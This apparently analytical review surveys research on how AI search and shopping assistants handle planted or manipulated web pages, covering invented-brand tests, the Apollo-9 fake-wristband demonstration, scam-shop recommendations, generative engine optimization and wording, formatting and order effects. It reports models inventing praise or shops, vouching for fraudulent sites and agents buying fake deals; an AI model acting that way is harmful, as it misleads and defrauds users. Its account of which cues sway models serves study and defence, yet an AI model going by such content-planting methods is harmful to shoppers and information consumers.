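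The pages do contain some clues. Seven of them never mention Langyu, although the same is true of many real brands. Changing a name can also leave details that don't fit, like the Washington Monument in the passage about London that Xie and colleagues described. A phone with an unknown maker's name and a famous maker's model number would look odd to anyone who follows the market. This could be one reason models did best with phones, since changing a restaurant's name leaves almost no clues.

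FORGE's rates therefore reflect both a failure to notice fakes and a willingness to recommend unfamiliar brands, and shoppers may want the latter. Swapping in a real but little-known brand could help separate the two. If models recommended it as often as the invented one, the rates would mostly reflect openness to unfamiliar brands. It would also help to know how often each model recommended the original brand when the pages were unaltered, since the fake took that brand's place. Luo and Chen used the unaltered pages to check whether the invented names appeared by chance, not to measure this.

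Recommending Langyu is a mistake because the buyer can't buy a product that doesn't exist. Whether the model also judged the evidence badly depends on what it could have found out. FORGE's models couldn't search for the manufacturer, though many deployed assistants can. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, tested assistants on an invented brand in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*. Gemini often refused to treat the brand as real because it could find no trace of it. ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions about the brand correctly, while Perplexity failed about 40% of them, partly because it confused the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi.

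Those questions named the brand, so the assistant had something specific to look up. A request for the five best kettles names no brand, so the assistant would have to decide on its own to check each name it found. Checking would also fail if somebody had planted other pages about the brand, as the data-void experiments showed.

The invented praise is easier to judge because it would be an error even if Langyu were a real company. The models could have avoided it without looking anything up, by sticking to what the pages said.

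Luo and Chen call their figures lower bounds because they didn't search for the most effective kind of planted text. But the bounds apply only to pages that have already been retrieved, so the share of real shopping answers that contain an invented product could be far lower than any rate in FORGE.

### The Apollo-9 wristband

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed on 15 March 2026 that planted pages can lead chatbots to recommend a product that doesn't exist. For its annual consumer-rights programme, the 315 Gala, an industry insider invented a fitness wristband called the Apollo-9 and used commercial software to produce and publish fake articles about it. China Media Project (2026) reports that a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours and that several platforms did so three days later. Caixin Global (2026) reports that there were more than ten fake articles and that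 two AI models ranked the wristband highly within days.

The chatbot recommended the Apollo-9 to users who asked only which smart wristband to buy, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). The planted articles therefore competed with pages about real wristbands, unlike Germain's article about eating hot dogs. The chatbot repeated their claims that the wristband had "quantum-entanglement sensors" and "black hole-level battery life". A careful reader could have rejected the Apollo-9 from that description alone, whereas FORGE's fake products borrow plausible features from real ones.

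Some press reports, including *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), called the practice data poisoning, but the articles probably reached the chatbots through web search, since developers are unlikely to retrain a model within hours. A television demonstration also does not show how often the practice works. CGTN (2026) reported that one company in the programme said it could get a client's product into the top three on virtually any AI platform and that it had served more than 200 clients in a year. This sales claim is better evidence of demand for the service than of how well it works.

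The trade continued after the broadcast. China has since issued voluntary standards for GEO that cover vendor contracts, pricing and manipulation (Pentzek, 2026, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*). In November, undercover reporters for China Youth Online found several firms still selling placement in AI answers. Some firms said that sellers of health supplements needn't provide proof of their qualifications (王, 黄 and colleagues, 2026, *AI给你的标准答案，可能是商家花钱买来的*). Others offered to raise the ranking of individual lawyers and doctors. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor whom the reporters interviewed, pointed out that the planted material often looks like ordinary customer reviews, which makes it hard to treat as advertising under Chinese law.

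In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, 陈 and 朱 (2026), two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue that the company behind a model should not be fully liable for everything the model cites, but can't excuse itself by calling the technology neutral. They think its responsibility should depend on how much control it had and whether it was at fault. They place the main responsibility on businesses that order fabricated rankings or reviews, or knowingly allow them.

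### Real brands, risky shops

A shopper can also ask about a real brand and get the address of a fraudulent shop. In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 real brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock, and whether those brands had regional websites. The Verge reported the results in November. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

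About 9% of all answers showed a risky site. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it, so roughly 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. Antipov (2026) reported in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that in one case Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

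Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, so it has a commercial interest in finding risky shops, and its own researchers decided which sites to count. They included shops that impersonated a brand, suspected sellers of counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could take over. Podqi also prepared the questions, and some kinds produced far more risky sites than others. For questions about regional shops and international delivery, 16% of answers included risky sites. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so a single figure may soon be out of date.

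The test doesn't show where the assistants got the addresses. They could have learned an abandoned address in training, and Antipov notes that they sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Podqi's figures therefore measure how often a user sees a risky shop, whatever the cause, whereas FORGE measures only the effect of altered passages.

The security company Netcraft found a lower rate using a narrower definition and different questions. It asked four assistants for the login pages of large banks and retail brands. According to Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, 1.7% of the 2,905 answers contained malicious links.

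Some assistants can now buy products themselves. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models completed 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Claude Opus never bought it, but in FORGE, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended an invented brand in nearly half of its answers. The two tests set very different tasks and may have used different versions of Opus. The fake deal was also easier to spot, because most of FORGE's altered pages read like the genuine pages they came from.

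## Do wording and tone make a passage more likely to be used?

FORGE's main test swapped only the brand names on each page, so it shows little about whether the writing itself matters. Other researchers have tested this by rewriting passages and checking whether a model uses them more. Models usually favour passages that plainly address the question. Tone has mattered less, except that some models almost never favour a passage full of words like "might" and "possibly".

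### Contested questions

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) asked models questions on which the web disagrees, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and Google searches supplied pages arguing for each side. From each page, the researchers took the 512-token passage closest in meaning to the question. A model then read one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and had to give a one-word answer based only on those two passages.

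The researchers scored each paragraph by its win rate:

win rate = contests in which the model gave the paragraph's answer / all its contests

A paragraph was scored only if it faced at least five opponents, in both orders. Its win rate is the percentage of these contests it won. In the test of Llama 2, 912 paragraphs had enough opponents to be scored.

Relevance, measured by the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the paragraph, strongly predicted the win rate in four of the five models. The exception was GPT-4, but its analysis used only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models, and may have been too small to detect the effect. Readability and the number of different words did not predict the win rate in any of the five models.

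To separate relevance from other qualities, Wan and colleagues edited the "yes" paragraphs in ten ways and compared each edit with a control that only added a polite closing line. Six edits either added references to scientific sources, background information or an author's contact details, or made the text sound more confident, more technical or more objective. These edits made no difference or lowered the win rate compared with the control. The other four edits tied the paragraph more closely to the question, for example by adding related keywords, and raised the win rate substantially.

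One of those four edits added a sentence stating the paragraph's answer outright, so "relevance" here includes how directly a paragraph answers the question as well as whether it is on topic. A model that must answer in one word may favour the paragraph whose stance is easiest to identify.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore signs of credibility that people value, such as scientific references. Their evidence about people comes from earlier research, which did not use the same paragraphs. The models may also have been right to ignore the references, since another language model had inserted them. But models respond to some signs of authority. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information attributed to institutions over information from individuals.

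When the models rated the credibility of single paragraphs from one to five, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs their answers favored. All five models date from 2023 and have long been superseded.

### Eighteen differences between two sources

Vishwakarma and colleagues' *What Gets Cited* tested six newer models on a much larger scale. GPT-4o collected 100 product reviews in 50 categories, replaced brand and publisher names with invented ones, and wrote pairs of versions that differed in one of 18 factors. There were 80 pairs for each factor and three wordings of each question. Each model was given every combination in both orders, five times each, for 80 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 2,400 trials per factor. Source order was one of the 18 factors and needed only 1,200 trials. The total was 42,000 trials per model, or 252,000 overall.

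The outcome was which source the model cited first. About 86% of answers contained only one link, so the first source cited was usually the only one. The table gives odds ratios for some of the factors. A ratio above 1 means the model favoured the first version named in the row.

| Versions compared | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
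| On topic or off topic | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 221 | >10,000 | >10,000 |
| With or without the question's key terms | 9.41 | 17.0 | 16.4 | 5.99 | 14.4 | 40.0 |
| Confident or hedged | 599 | 754 | 10.6 | 2.67 | 5.44 | 4.75 |
| With or without evidence for claims | 8.00 | >10,000 | 46.3 | 2.73 | 5.91 | 2.09 |
| Consistent or self-contradictory | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.72 | 2.19 | 4.09 | 1.74 |
| Neutral or promotional | 1.45 | 362 | 2.02 | 1.31 | 1.81 | 2.08 |

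(The paper's results call the fourth model GPT-5, but its description of the method names GPT-5 Nano.)

Because one of two sources wins each trial, a ratio converts directly into a probability for a typical pair:

p = ratio / (1 + ratio)

A ratio of 2.67 means the model cited the confident version first about 73% of the time. A ratio of 10.6 corresponds to 91%, and 754 to 99.9%.

If the losing version had won just one of 2,400 trials, the odds would be 2,399 to 1, and if it had won none, they would be infinite. A finite ratio above 10,000 must therefore come from the fitted statistical model rather than from counting wins. The model's estimate can grow almost without limit when one side hardly ever loses. The difference between 221 and 10,000 is only the difference between winning 99.5% and 99.99% of the time.

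The results for dates are another reason not to treat these ratios as precise measures of preference. Gemini favoured a recent date over no date by a ratio of 1.99, and no date over an old date by 2.32. If these preferences lay on a single scale, the ratio for a recent date over an old one would be about 4.6 (1.99 × 2.32), but the measured ratio was above 10,000. Perhaps Gemini compared the dates directly when both passages had one.

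Vishwakarma and colleagues write that topic, price information, a recent date and list position each had ratios above 100 in all six models. But in their own figures, the ratio was as low as 6.26 for including a price and 14.4 for a recent date over an old one.

Hedged versions lost in every model, but by far more in Gemini and Claude than in the GPT models. The paper's example of hedging puts several qualifiers in one sentence and hedges even a measured specification, so the test may not predict how models treat ordinary caution. The result is compatible with the earlier finding that extra confidence did not help, because heavy hedging can hurt a passage even if a clear passage gains nothing from sounding bolder.

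Promotional tone had a statistically reliable effect in only two or three of the six models. Claude's ratio of 362 was reported with a warning about the quality of the statistical fit. Contradictions had surprisingly little effect. In a typical pair, Claude cited the self-contradictory version first about 26% of the time but the hedged version only about 0.1% of the time, whereas a careful human reader would probably worry more about the contradictions.

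GPT-4o wrote the versions, which may differ from one another more than real pages do. The standing instructions required the models to cite the search results and use no prior knowledge, so they were not supposed to discount a claim that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The three researchers work at Sprinklr, a marketing-software company, and turned their results into a checklist for people who want their pages cited. The company therefore has an interest in finding that wording matters.

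The experiment also measured which page a model cited first. In most comparisons, the two versions stated the same facts about the product, so the first citation doesn't show which claims the model adopted. All six models now have successors.

### Rewriting pages for visibility

The study that gave generative engine optimization its name made wording look more powerful. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024), in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, took the top five Google results for each question, had a language model rewrite one of them in nine different ways, and gave all five to GPT-3.5. They measured each source's share of the answer:

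share = words in sentences citing the source / all words in the answer

Their main measure also gave more weight to sentences near the start, and they scaled the scores so that the five shares added up to 100%.

| Rewrite | Average share |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Added quotations | 27.2% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% |
| Added references | 24.6% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
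| Added keywords | 17.7% |

The paper's widely quoted claim that GEO can raise visibility "by up to 40%" refers to the increase from 19.3% to 27.2%, which is about 8 percentage points, or 41% in relative terms. Visibility here means how much of an answer drew on a page the model had already received, not how often a search would find the page or a reader would visit it. Aggarwal and colleagues did not consider the gain from an authoritative tone significant.

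They also tried some of the rewrites on Perplexity, where adding quotations raised the average share from 24.1% to 29.1%. But in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) points out that this test used 200 examples and supplied the texts as uploaded files.

Another criticism, made in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), is that the original GEO study gave no confidence intervals. The paper found that a website's measured share of citations in OpenAI's SearchGPT often has an interval 5 to 7 points wide. The GEO study averaged over many questions, which should reduce random variation, but without intervals a reader can't tell by how much.

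*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) retested most of the rewrites on more than 1,900 questions and product searches, using GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers measured whether a rewritten document moved up in the order of citations. With GPT-4o-mini, they found a significant improvement in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area. All three were in product searches and came from two methods the researchers had added themselves. With Claude, they found no significant improvement for any method.

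An authoritative tone moved a document's citation up by at most 0.11 places with GPT-4o-mini. Adding statistics, which had worked well in the original study, moved it down by 0.53 places on general web questions and 0.80 on debate questions. The order in which the model received the documents had a far larger effect than any rewrite. The few gains shrank towards zero as more of the competing documents used the same method, because one citation can move up only if another moves down.

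Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the GEO study's to what each study measured. A page with more quotations gives the model more text to repeat, which can increase the page's share of the answer without making the model cite it earlier. This probably explains part of the difference, but the GEO study also found an increase in share when it gave earlier sentences more weight. The two studies also used different models, questions and numbers of documents.

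A rewrite can also make a page harder to find. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test that included the search stage and used 171,003 documents. In that test, rewriting a page's main text made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and reduced its final citations by about 6%. In the data-void study by Guerra and colleagues, features such as added statistics had no detectable effect on pages with almost no competition.

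The most recent retest used live web pages. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published six versions of a product page for each of 80 invented brands. The versions had the same specifications and nearly the same price, but differed in their descriptions and reviews. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the page addresses and asked them to rank the six versions. Claude ranked the same texts without web access. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best.

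| Model | Unedited version | Version with added statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 5.28 | 3.18 |
| Grok (Expert mode) | 5.84 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 4.88 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.85 | 4.74 |

Claude ranked the unedited version first for 45% of brands, more often than any other version, while ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini usually placed it near the bottom. The statistics themselves may not explain this, because the other rewritten versions also ranked above the unedited one on average on those three systems. Any two of the three ranked the same version first for only 49% to 66% of brands.

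Each product's name included either its rewriting method or the word "Original", and the researchers tried neutral names only with ChatGPT. Neutral names improved the average rank of the version with statistics by 0.6 places. Claude may therefore have preferred the unedited text partly because of its label. The researchers also supplied every page to be ranked, so the test shows how models compare live pages, not whether they would find them.

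### Machine-written passages

Language models now write many planted pages, and several studies have found that models are more likely to use such text. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan et al., 2024) paired a Wikipedia passage with one of similar length that a language model had written about the same question. Only one of the two led to the correct answer. On a set of real Google questions, GPT-4 answered 91.3% correctly when the machine-written passage was the correct one, but only 17.7% when the Wikipedia passage was. It had answered all the questions in the second group correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone.

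GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models showed the same preference, and models also favoured passages written by other models. Agreement between a passage and the model's memory did not explain the preference. When GPT-3.5's own answer differed from both passages, the model still gave the machine-written passage's answer 67.8% of the time and the Wikipedia passage's answer 12.9% of the time.

Relevance seems to be one of the causes. The machine-written passages shared more words with the question, and the preference was stronger where this difference was larger. The passages also differed in completeness, because the retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia articles into pieces of about 100 words. To test this, Tan and colleagues generated longer texts and cut them to a similar length. They measured the preference as

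preference = (G − R) / (G + R)

where G is the share of answers taken from the generated passage and R the share taken from the retrieved one. The value is 0 when a model uses both equally. On the Google questions, cutting the generated text at the end of a sentence lowered GPT-3.5's preference from 0.75 to 0.49 and that of Llama 2 13B from 0.61 to 0.26. Part of the apparent preference for machine-written text was thus a preference for text that covers its subject completely.

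A later test also supports this. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared ways of rewriting or shortening the same retrieved documents, some with a language model and some without. Among methods that kept the information needed for the answer, those without a language model scored within 1 to 2 percentage points of summaries by Google's Gemma, the best-known alternative in the comparison. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which a passage's factual accuracy mattered more than who had written it.

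 That test did not pit a false passage against a true one, so it doesn't rule out the effect that Tan and colleagues found.

Style may have more influence when there is no single correct answer. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models choosing between descriptions of products or academic papers mostly picked those written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over those written by people. The live-page experiment allows a rough comparison with current models because a simple template program wrote its unedited versions and language models wrote the rewrites. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ranked the template text low, but Claude ranked it high. However, the rewrites were meant to promote the products, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of authorship.

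Retrievers can have a similar bias. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reviews evidence that embedding retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, and mixed results for retrievers that match words. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the bias mainly to stylistic patterns in the data used to train retrievers, and finds that passage length alone does not explain it. However, after such training, the retriever Contriever significantly favoured human-written text on three of nine collections and machine-written text on two others.

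### Informative cues that are cheap to fake

Many of the features that models favour are reasonable grounds for choosing a source. A buyer needs the price, a recent test may replace an older one, and a claim with evidence deserves more weight than one without. A cue is informative if it appears more often in true passages than in false ones. How much it should change a reader's mind depends on the ratio of those two frequencies:

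odds that a passage is honest, given the cue = odds before × P(cue | honest) / P(cue | planted)

Suppose 60% of honest kettle reviews and 20% of planted ones give exact measurements. Finding measurements in a review would then triple the odds that it is honest (0.6 / 0.2 = 3). If everyone who plants reviews starts inventing measurements and honest reviewers change nothing, the 20% rises to 100% and the factor falls to 0.6 (0.6 / 1), so measurements would count slightly against a review.

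Numbers are easy to invent. In the live-page experiment, the method for adding statistics allowed hypothetical data, and an automated check found numbers that the product specifications did not support in all 80 descriptions it produced. The check flagged only 6 of the 320 descriptions from the other four methods. Three people reviewed a sample of 50 descriptions, and their majority verdict matched the automated check every time. Kong and colleagues could run this check because they had the true specifications, but for a Quellmar kettle, the only specifications might be those in the planted post.

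Martinez proposes four tests to separate honest editing from manipulation. The facts and qualifications must remain true; the statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable; the text must contain no hidden commands to the model; and it must disclose commercial interests and treat competitors fairly. A generator that sees only the passage can look for commands, but it needs outside information to apply most of the other tests. The survey also warns that a fabricated statistic may make a model reuse a passage more and make its answer less reliable.

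Penalising hedged language can particularly disadvantage honest writers. A magazine that has tested a dozen kettles may have to say that two of them might differ only because of measurement error, whereas someone describing a made-up kettle has no measurements to qualify.

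## Do layout and order change what the model repeats?

Layout, such as whether a passage is a block of prose or a list under headings, seems to affect how much credit a page gets in an answer more than which facts the answer states. The effect of a passage's position among the retrieved passages differs from model to model, and it looks larger in raw figures than it is because search engines tend to put better pages first.

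### What survives conversion to text

Headings on a web page appear in large type. A model that receives only text can recognise a heading if the conversion software marks it with ordinary characters, such as a number sign at the start of the line. List items begin with a hyphen or a number, and vertical bars separate the cells of a table row. Selvam and Ghosh found table rows of this kind in 21% of the search results they archived. The model receives all these markers as ordinary tokens. Colour and highlighting have no common equivalent in plain text, so converters usually drop them.

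Losing formatting matters when the formatting carries meaning. For example, a shop might cross out a kettle's old price and print the new one beside it. If the conversion removes the line through the old price, the model receives two prices and no sign of which one applies.

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, measured this loss in office documents. Of roughly 6,460 Word files containing policies and procedures, 32.8% had deliberate red text or highlighting, and 10.3% had it on a sentence that stated an obligation. For 76 documents, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list every requirement that the author had singled out, then compared its answers with the formatting in the original files.

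Their score, F1, combines precision (the share of listed requirements that the author had marked) with recall (the share of marked requirements that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Conversion method | Keeps colour and highlighting? | F1 | Precision | Unmarked requirements wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' parser | Yes | 0.690 | 82% | 1.1% |
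| docx2python | Yes | 0.586 | 80% | 1.0% |
| docling | No | 0.150 | 20% | 4.3% |
| Plain text | No | 0.075 | 44% | 0.5% |

From these figures, recall is about 59% with the researchers' parser, 12% with docling and 4% with plain text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model guesses when the formatting is missing from its input, citing the fourfold rise in wrongly listed requirements. That fits the docling results, but with plain text the model wrongly listed fewer requirements than with any other method and mostly left out the marked ones. Plain text did badly with all six models they tested (five versions of Claude, plus GPT-5.6).

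Removing only the highlighting lowered the average score by 0.30, and removing only the colour lowered it by 0.26. Removing bold, italics or strikethrough made no measurable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that writers use bold too often for it to signal anything. But the test counted a requirement as marked only if it was red or highlighted, so it was very unlikely to detect an effect of bold.

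Conversion can turn an accurate document into a false passage. When an editor tracks changes in Word, the file keeps the deleted text along with its replacement. In 3 of 28 such revisions, the plain-text conversion kept only the old value. A model that repeated this value would misreport the document while matching the passage it was given, even though nobody had attacked the system. Footnotes can disappear too. In a Microsoft test of questions about office files, the four other converters scored zero on all eight questions about footnotes.

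Zhao and colleagues built the parser that performed best, and their main test used questions directly about formatting. Plain text scored 98% on the Microsoft test's questions about ordinary text, so losing formatting probably matters little when the words alone contain the answer.

### Prose or structured text

To test whether headings and lists affect citations, Selvam and Ghosh replayed their archived searches, in which their GPT-5.4 agent had answered 129 everyday questions. They chose 113 pairs of pages from these searches without looking at which pages the original answers had cited. Both pages in a pair came from the same search and supported the same fact, so an answer could properly cite either one.

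They picked one page in each pair as the target and had another model, Grok 4.3, rewrite it once as continuous prose and once with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. Both versions had to keep the same claims, figures and caveats, and their average lengths were almost identical. The researchers put one version into the saved record, left everything else unchanged, and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again. They did this for both versions and both page orders, which produced 452 answers. Some questions concerned the same fact, so the researchers treated the 113 pairs as 89 independent groups in their analysis.

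The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version, which averaged 2.69 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.20 to 0.84). That increase is substantial for the page, though the agent's original answers had a median of 29 citations. The total number of citations did not rise, and the other page in the pair lost almost nothing (0.02 citations). Structure increased the target page's citations in 37 groups, reduced them in 23 and made no difference in 29.

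The researchers chose their main question in advance: does structure make a model more likely to cite a page at all? They estimated an increase of 4.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to +10.4, so the result is inconclusive. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect an effect of about 8.5 points, but not a smaller one.

In one pair, both pages came from the US State Department and explained that some countries require a passport to be valid for six months beyond the trip. GPT-5.4 cited the target page three times in one answer and four times in another when the page was structured, but never when it was prose. It cited the other page in all four answers, so a reader would have had a source for the rule either way.

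This pair is an extreme case, but the wider results also suggest that structure affected the credit more than it affected the content of the answers. In a check by a language model, the answers stated the facts supported by both pages about equally often under either version (a difference of 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +3.2). The check doesn't cover claims that appear on only one page, as a planted claim often would.

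### The word-preserving test

The two versions of each page also differed in wording. Only 36% of the sentences in the structured versions appeared word for word in the prose versions, so the extra citations could have come from the phrasing. Selvam and Ghosh therefore ran another test in which they kept the exact words of the prose version and put each sentence on its own line as a list item.

Across all 113 pairs, the list format raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 points (interval 1.1 to 12.4). The researchers then generated new answers for 30 of the 89 groups. In those groups, the list format had lowered the chance by 1.7 points in the first run and lowered it by 8.3 points in the second, an average change of −5.0 points (interval −11.7 to +0.8). Thirty groups are too few to show that lists reduce citations, but the reversal means the first result is not good evidence that they increase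 them.

Random variation makes such reversals more likely. GPT-5.4 changed 15% of its citation decisions when it answered again from identical input, adding a citation to the target in 6 of 120 answers and dropping it in 12. The exact number of citations changed in 38% of answers.

The researchers' estimates show how much repetition would help. In the main experiment, the effect of structure on being cited at all had a variance of about 0.112 across groups, of which 0.050 came from this randomness. If they generated *k* answers for each condition and averaged them, the variance would be

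variance = 0.062 + 0.050 / k

One answer per condition gives 0.112, and five give 0.072. The remaining 0.062 reflects real differences between groups, so a precise estimate also needs more questions. The average increase in the number of citations was steadier, at 0.54 in the first run and 0.55 in the second for the same 30 groups, although the second interval just included zero.

### Why another experiment found almost no effect

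Vishwakarma and colleagues tested 18 factors, including whether a text was organised into sections or written in dense paragraphs. The odds ratios for the six models ranged from 0.78 to 1.68, so in a typical pair, the structured version was cited first between 44% and 63% of the time. The researchers concluded that formatting had no reliable effect.

This result is compatible with the 0.50 extra citations because the two experiments measured different outcomes. Vishwakarma and colleagues recorded only which source a model cited first, and most of their answers contained a single link. In a long answer, a page can go from two citations to three without becoming the first source cited. Selvam and Ghosh also recorded which page in each pair the model cited first, and they found no significant effect of structure on that outcome after correcting for multiple tests.

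The models also read different amounts of text. Two product reviews are easy to compare in any format, but the research agent typically collected a dozen pages for each question. Headings may help a model find the relevant part of that much text, although neither experiment tested this. Finally, Grok's rewriting changed both the wording and the layout, and the word-preserving test could not rule out the wording as the cause.

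Evidence from live websites also gives little support to the idea that formatting gets a page cited. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. In the larger of their two collections, they compared pages within the same website and found no robust link between citations and the number of headings, lists or tables.

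Comparing pages from different websites would have been misleading, because blocks of frequently asked questions were more common on websites that the assistants cited often for other reasons. Pages with such a block had 18.1% more citations across websites but 3.4% fewer within a website, and the 3.4% difference could be due to chance. Chen and Koudas counted a page only once per answer, so their results don't contradict an increase in repeated citations within an answer.

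### Lost in the middle

Research on passage order grew quickly after Liu, Lin and colleagues published *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage in each set contained the answer, and they moved it to different positions. The table shows the share of correct answers with 20 passages.

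| Position of the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of questions correctly with no passages, and did no better when the answer was in the middle of the list. Claude 1.3 answered 48.3% correctly without passages and did better with them wherever the answer was. Its accuracy varied by only about four points across positions.

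Models may have learned from their training text that search results come in order of relevance, which would make it reasonable to favour the first ones. To test this, the researchers told the models that the order was random and shuffled all the passages except the one containing the answer. Accuracy was still highest when that passage was at the beginning or end of the list.

Position affects newer models much less on this task. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 documents in four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the original experiment. The small model Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of 6.8 points. Some of the improvement may come from an easier test, since the other 19 documents were random, whereas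 the original experiment mainly used passages that closely matched the question.

Ordinary retrieval adds a further complication, because some passages are on topic but misleading. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how strongly a passage without the answer tempts a model to answer anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − p(model declines to answer | question, passage)

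With the embedding retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one passage in the top ten that scored above 0.8. In the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, these passages did more damage at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle. Useful passages also helped more at the beginning or end.

The two effects largely cancelled out. When Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages in five different ways, Qwen's accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 71.7%, and no arrangement differed significantly from a random shuffle. They found the same with three Llama models. They suggest that this is because a retriever puts both useful and misleading passages near the top, so moving the top passages to the best positions helps both kinds. Individual answers could still change while average accuracy stays stable, since an arrangement that puts a misleading passage in a favourable position might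 decide the answer to one question but help with another.

### Why rank figures mislead

In the original searches by Selvam and Ghosh, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that ranked first when it first saw them and 42.8% of those that ranked fifth. This 42.3-point gap may reflect relevance rather than position, because search engines try to put the most relevant pages first.

An invented example shows how relevance alone could produce the gap. Suppose that a model cites 90% of relevant pages and 30% of marginal ones, wherever they appear. If 90% of first-place pages and 20% of fifth-place pages are relevant, the citation rates are:

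- first place: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%
- fifth place: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

The gap is 42 points even though the model ignores order completely.

To isolate the effect of order, Selvam and Ghosh swapped the two pages in each pair and changed nothing else. In the main experiment, putting the target above the other page raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 points (interval 1.1 to 14.9), but the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate set of 56 pairs, the effect was 0.0 points (interval −5.4 to +5.4).

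Subtracting these figures from 42.3 would not give the exact contribution of relevance, because the swaps moved a page by only about two places on average, and the main experiment used rewritten pages while the separate set used the original text. In the main experiment, ten pairs swapped first and fifth place, and the effect there was 30 points, with an interval from 0 to 60. In nine such pairs in the separate set, the effect was zero. Order may therefore have a large effect in some searches, but these results don't justify attributing all 42.3 points to it.

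### ChatGPT and Gemini with the order randomised

A larger experiment in October 2026 found a clear effect of source order in one company's model and none in another's. Chen and Koudas took 100 real questions with eight sources each, and showed the models each source's title and three most relevant paragraphs. They rotated the list so that every source appeared once in every position. The 9,600 answers came from GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the small models they had used to study ChatGPT and Gemini.

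The GPT model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, a difference of 17.6 points before rounding. Gemini's rate stayed between 57% and 59% in every position. Even with the order randomised, sources that ChatGPT's own search had ranked higher were more likely to be cited. Position therefore explains part of the advantage of top-ranked pages in ChatGPT, and their quality or relevance explains another part.

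The experiment doesn't show why the two models differ. Both are small, so size alone can't be the reason. The number of pages each model cites also explains little of the difference. ChatGPT cited far fewer pages than Gemini in the 90-day collection (2.0 per answer compared with 10.1), and a model that cites only two pages might choose the first suitable ones, but the two models' citation rates were much closer in the experiment. Differences in training are another possible reason.

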